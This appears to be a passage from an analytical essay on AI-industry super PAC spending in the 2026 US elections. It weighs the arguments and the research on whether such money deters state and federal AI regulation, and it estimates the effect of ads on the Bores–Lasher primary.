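Passing any of them will be much harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. The rule also helps his network, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one.

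States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues found that many of the winning candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, so new laws on those subjects are more likely than further laws like SB 53.

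## Whether the money defeats electoral accountability: the arguments and the research

Some critics of the AI industry believe its political money scares legislators away from regulating frontier developers, while others think it mainly annoys voters. Leading the Future says it is arguing for a national standard, but more cynical observers think voters are choosing between companies. Research on elections and lobbying suggests that money matters most in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, and in determining whom legislators meet. It seems to matter much less in general elections.

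### Whether the money silences regulators

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the donors behind Leading the Future were "a really small group of people that wants to make a very big splash". He said before the November elections that their spending was working and would bring results once the new Congress took office. Public Citizen calls such super PACs, which follow the model of the crypto network Fairshake, "corporate supremacist", according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

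Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "Be afraid", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the money as a way to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

This argument can hold even if the network wins few races. A state legislator who sees a one-in-twenty chance of facing an $8 million campaign might drop an AI bill that few constituents have asked for, because the campaign could end her career and dropping the bill would do her little harm.

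The best objection is that legislators have kept regulating. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws two weeks after Alex Bores lost, and Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write the California and Colorado laws, both won seats in Congress. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News. Legislators who take on the industry may therefore attract financial support as well as attacks.

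Critics can reply that Wiener was already well known to people who donate to AI safety causes, and that an obscure legislator could not count on $3 million. They can also point out that Illinois legislators passed their bill before Bores lost. But these replies support only a weaker claim, that the money makes some legislators more cautious. Ghosh's prediction cannot be tested until the new Congress starts work in January.

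### Whether the money fails once voters care

Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that he expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. Brad Carson of Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Guardrails Alliance has built its strategy on the same belief and says it will keep opposing candidates the AI industry supports.

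There is some evidence that attacking the industry has become a normal way to campaign. No Democratic election ad mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico. In the 2026 elections 659 ads did, and another 387 attacked large technology companies, at a total cost of over $103 million. The same report has groups that favour regulation outspending the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. (Other counts are higher for both sides, probably because they include more kinds of spending.)

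Heavy spending can fail to win an election when voters are paying attention. Citizens Union (2025) found that groups supporting former Governor Andrew Cuomo spent roughly $28 million in New York City's 2025 mayoral general election, 83 per cent of all outside spending in the race. Cuomo lost, as he had in the primary.

But a New York mayoral election gets months of news coverage, while a California Assembly primary gets very little, and most voters have an opinion of a former governor before they see any ads. The AI industry can lose the public argument over data centres and still get its way on audits or incident reports, which few voters follow. Bores also lost despite the backlash, even though he talked about the industry's money more than almost any other candidate.

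Jacquez's side could answer that opponents can now tell voters who is paying, as Jackie Elward did in her successful Assembly campaign. That gives the industry a reason to be careful about whom it supports. But disclosure doesn't help much in a race where nobody can afford to spread the message. Transformer concluded from the New York primary that AI was "not currently a winning issue", but that opposing the industry "might not be catastrophic either". The November results are consistent with that.

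### Whether the spending is ordinary advocacy

Leading the Future says it is advancing "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" in Washington and the states. After Bores lost, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said the network supported "a thoughtful and substantive dialogue" about AI policy. Its defenders can add that the Constitution protects independent spending, that unions and environmental groups also buy ads, and that voters make the final decision. A federal standard would need votes from both parties in the Senate, so an industry that wants one has good reason to seek allies in both.

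Most of the ads in both Manhattan and Texas contained very little discussion of AI. Such spending can be legal and still leave voters unaware of what they are deciding.

The network could reply that every group advertises on the subjects voters care about most, as Public First did in Texas. This is a good answer to the charge that Leading the Future behaves unusually badly. But when groups advertise this way, a candidate's victory is little evidence of whether voters want a national AI standard, so the network can't treat its win rate as public approval of its agenda.

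### Whether voters are choosing between companies

*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel 2026) describes the campaign spending as reflecting political divisions within the AI industry. On this view, voters can choose between the preferences of Anthropic's supporters and those of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. One reader of Transformer's article on the New York primary wrote that Bores would be more credible "if he wasn't taking millions from Anthropic". Anthropic had in fact barred Public First Action from using its gift in elections, but many voters probably shared that reader's impression.

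The view is most convincing about which policies get discussed. Neither network's stated aims include the pause in AI development that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want, or a tax on AI companies like the one Bores proposed. If candidates learn to choose policies that one of the networks will pay to defend, they may neglect ideas that neither supports.

However, disagreement between companies can help voters. Anthropic told legislators it could live with disclosure rules, which made it harder for other developers to claim such rules were unworkable. Public First Action also has donors besides Anthropic, though many are anonymous. Voters in dozens of places rejected data centres in November, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition. Companies strongly influence which AI bills legislators discuss, but they do not control every choice voters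 make.

### What campaigns and ads do to votes

The largest review of experiments on campaign persuasion suggests that the industry has little reason to spend on general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments with nine new studies. Most of the experiments compared the choices of voters randomly assigned to receive mail, phone calls, visits or ads with those of voters who received nothing. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on voters' choices was zero.

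The best estimate from the earlier experiments was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 voters it contacts, and the evidence allowed for at most one in 175. Contact months before the election often changed people's minds, but the effect had faded in the experiments where researchers checked again later.

Kalla and Broockman did find clear effects in primaries and ballot-measure votes, probably because voters could not simply follow their party. This matters for AI industry spending because, by UA.News's count, Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, about half of its reported total.

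Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television ads. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes a larger study of these ads by the political scientist Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors, who examined more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president to state treasurer. Campaigns often advertise where they already expect to do well, which can make ads look more effective than they are. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared neighbouring counties in the same state that saw different numbers of ads because they belonged to different television markets.

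The table shows how many percentage points of the vote a candidate gained from running 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months.

| Office | Gain from 100 extra ads |
|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

In one study, an ad for a candidate for treasurer had roughly 17 times the effect of an ad for a presidential candidate. Voters knew less about candidates for lower offices, so they learned more from the ads. The study did not cover state legislatures, but ads could be especially effective there for the same reason. This may help explain how outside groups overcame Ada Briceño's early lead in a California Assembly primary.

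Even so, moving from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage changed the result of a House race by only about 0.9 points. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can matter in a close race. By these estimates, Leading the Future's ads would not have changed who won in the many safe seats it targeted.

### How many votes the ads could have moved in New York

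Lasher beat Bores by four points, a margin small enough for advertising to have mattered. Outside spending favored Bores by a net of about $4.7 million, counting attacks on Lasher as support for Bores.

Think Big's entries in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) give the cost of each purchase but not how often the ad ran, so the number of ads has to be estimated from a price per ad. A broadcast political ad cost about $650 on average nationally in the 2016 elections. New York is a much more expensive market, so this estimate assumes $2,000. Bores's net advantage would have paid for about 2,300 extra ads at that price. At the House rate of 0.09 points per 100 ads, those ads would have raised his share of the votes cast for the two leading candidates by 2.1 points.

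Suppose also that 100,000 people voted. Lasher and Bores together would have received about 74,000 votes, and Lasher would have won by 4,000. The net spending would have moved about 1,550 votes from Lasher to Bores. Each of those votes narrows the gap by two, so without any outside spending Lasher would have won by about 7,100. (A different turnout would change the number of votes moved and Lasher's margin by the same proportion.)

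The table repeats this calculation for particular groups, leaving everything else in the race unchanged. It also shows the result if each ad had cost $4,000.

| Spending removed | Winner at $2,000 per ad | Winner at $4,000 per ad |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Bores by 1,400 | Lasher by 1,300 |
| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC | Bores by 2,700 | Lasher by 700 |
| All AI groups, for and against Bores | Lasher by 12,400 | Lasher by 8,200 |
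| All outside groups | Lasher by 7,100 | Lasher by 5,600 |

The claim that Bores lost the race because of Think Big's spending depends heavily on the price of an ad. The spending would have been enough to decide the race if each ad cost less than about $2,700. Each ad may have had a larger effect than the published study found, because that study covered general elections and all the candidates in this primary were Democrats. But some of the money went to mail, online ads and other costs, and each extra ad probably had less effect in a district where groups had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

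Removing all the AI groups is a more realistic test than removing Think Big alone, because Think Big's attacks drew in much of the money spent defending Bores. Without any of the groups, he loses by eight to twelve points, which is more than he actually lost by, so on this estimate the fight between the AI networks helped him overall. An independent poll in April had him losing by nine points, although both sides had already run some ads by then.

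The estimate also doesn't account for timing. If the effects of ads fade within days or weeks, the late surge of money for Bores should have had more effect than Think Big's earlier attacks. Since his position did not visibly improve, the estimate probably overstates the effect of the last few million dollars.

### Whether donors get more access

There is better experimental evidence that money helps donors get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen third of the offices this. In its emails to the rest,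 it called the members "local constituents".

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told about donors | Offices told about constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The percentages rest on small numbers. Eight of 64 offices offered donors a meeting with a member or chief of staff, compared with three of 127 for constituents. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The evidence that donors got more meetings with members themselves was weaker.

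The emails did not say that the donors had given to the legislator being contacted. This makes the result relevant to super PACs, which may not have spent anything on a particular member's race. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may hope for a donor's future support, or want to stop the donor from helping an opponent. Both motives would apply to a network with tens of millions of dollars left to spend. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), they argue that big donors must get access much more easily than the ordinary donors in the experiment.

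That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment could not test it. It also did not show that meetings change policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the chemical bill during the study, in equal proportions from both groups, which is too few to show much. Representative Val Hoyle's dealings with Leading the Future leave the same question open.

Access could matter more for frontier AI than for the chemical bill. Few legislators can judge whether an audit requirement is workable or a computing threshold is too low, so they depend on people who understand the technology. If donors explain the technology to senior staff while everyone else meets a junior aide, donors' views of what is practical may shape the bill. Developers would still get many of these meetings without donating.

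### Why more money does not reliably change laws

Researchers have struggled to show that political money changes what legislators do. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2003, and Kalla and Broockman report that more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or pointed the other way. Ansolabehere and his colleagues also asked why companies spend so little on politics if money buys policy. Nvidia, for example, spent about $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, roughly 0.01 per cent of the estimated $50 billion in sales that export controls have cost it. It would have reason to spend far more if lobbying could reliably lift the controls.

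Ansolabehere and his colleagues concluded in 2003 that most political giving is closer to participation than to investment. That description fits an AI worker who gives a few thousand dollars to Bores much better than it fits Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million, because the firm invests in companies that regulation would affect. Super PACs also did not exist in 2003, so the older research provides little evidence about gifts of this size.

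The weak results may also reflect how donors choose whom to support. Leading the Future backed Representative Jay Obernolte, who already wanted to preempt state laws, so a researcher who compared donations with votes could wrongly credit the money for his position. The network also backed Hoyle, who had criticised preemption. If donors give to legislators who doubt their position and win over only some of them, the money can appear to have no effect even though it changed a few votes.

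Money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. In their 2009 research on lobbying in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues stressed that defenders of existing policy have an advantage over groups that want to change it. A bill has to survive committees, two chambers and a possible veto, while its opponents need to win at only one of these stages. According to NDTV Profit, opponents of AI rules who have access to lawmakers can also use that access to extract concessions.

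This advantage has worked both for and against the industry. When California and New York had no frontier safety laws, companies needed only to delay or weaken each bill, and they often succeeded. Once the states had passed those laws, the industry had to persuade Congress to change the status quo, and every attempt at preemption since 2025 has failed. Overriding an existing law is harder than weakening a new bill, and the money does not seem to have become less effective between the two campaigns. Supporters of a federal safety law now also have to persuade Congress to change the status quo.

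### How researchers could measure deterrence

Researchers can count ads, meetings and votes, but a bill that a legislator never introduces leaves no roll call and often no public record. The legislator may not want to admit fearing a super PAC, and may have had other reasons to drop the bill. The best-known evidence in the AI cases is an anonymous source's guess that Leading the Future scared Governor Hochul.

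Counting only the money donors spend can also hide deterrence. Kalla and Broockman compare this to police judging how much guns help robbers by looking only at robberies in which someone fires. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and the money it has left could make legislators more careful in 2027 even if none of it goes to ads. But the threat may be less frightening than it was a year ago, since AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties, according to Sledge.

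Legislators' requests to the lawyers who draft their bills would be a useful source. If a legislature released these records, even without names, researchers could count the AI safety bills that members requested and then abandoned. A rise in abandoned drafts after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, would be a sign of deterrence, especially if members kept introducing bills on other subjects, such as data privacy, at the usual rate.

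Researchers could also compare state legislators who hope to run for Congress with those who plan to retire. Bores became a target when he ran for Congress, so his experience should worry the first group more. Suppose the share of that group who sponsored AI safety bills fell from 10 to 6 per cent between 2025 and 2027, while the share among those planning to retire rose from 5 to 6 per cent. Fear of the network would be a plausible explanation, but ambitious legislators may also pay more attention to donors' opinions, or to a president who opposes state AI laws.

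An experiment modelled on the CREDO study could test more directly whether the spending deters legislators. An advocacy group could invite state legislators to sponsor an AI audit bill, and tell a randomly chosen half that Think Big had spent $8 million against the sponsor of a similar law. If fewer legislators in that half agreed to a meeting, the difference would measure how much the reminder deterred them. The group could tell another set of legislators about the $21 million spent defending Bores, to see whether the prospect of help offsets the threat. The reminder might have little effect if most legislators already knew about the spending.

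The legislative sessions that start in January 2027 will give researchers their first chance to compare bills from before and after Bores's defeat. The total number of AI bills will be a poor measure of the defeat's effect, because voters' anger about data centres could lead legislators to introduce more AI bills even if fear of a super PAC has stopped some from proposing rules for frontier developers.
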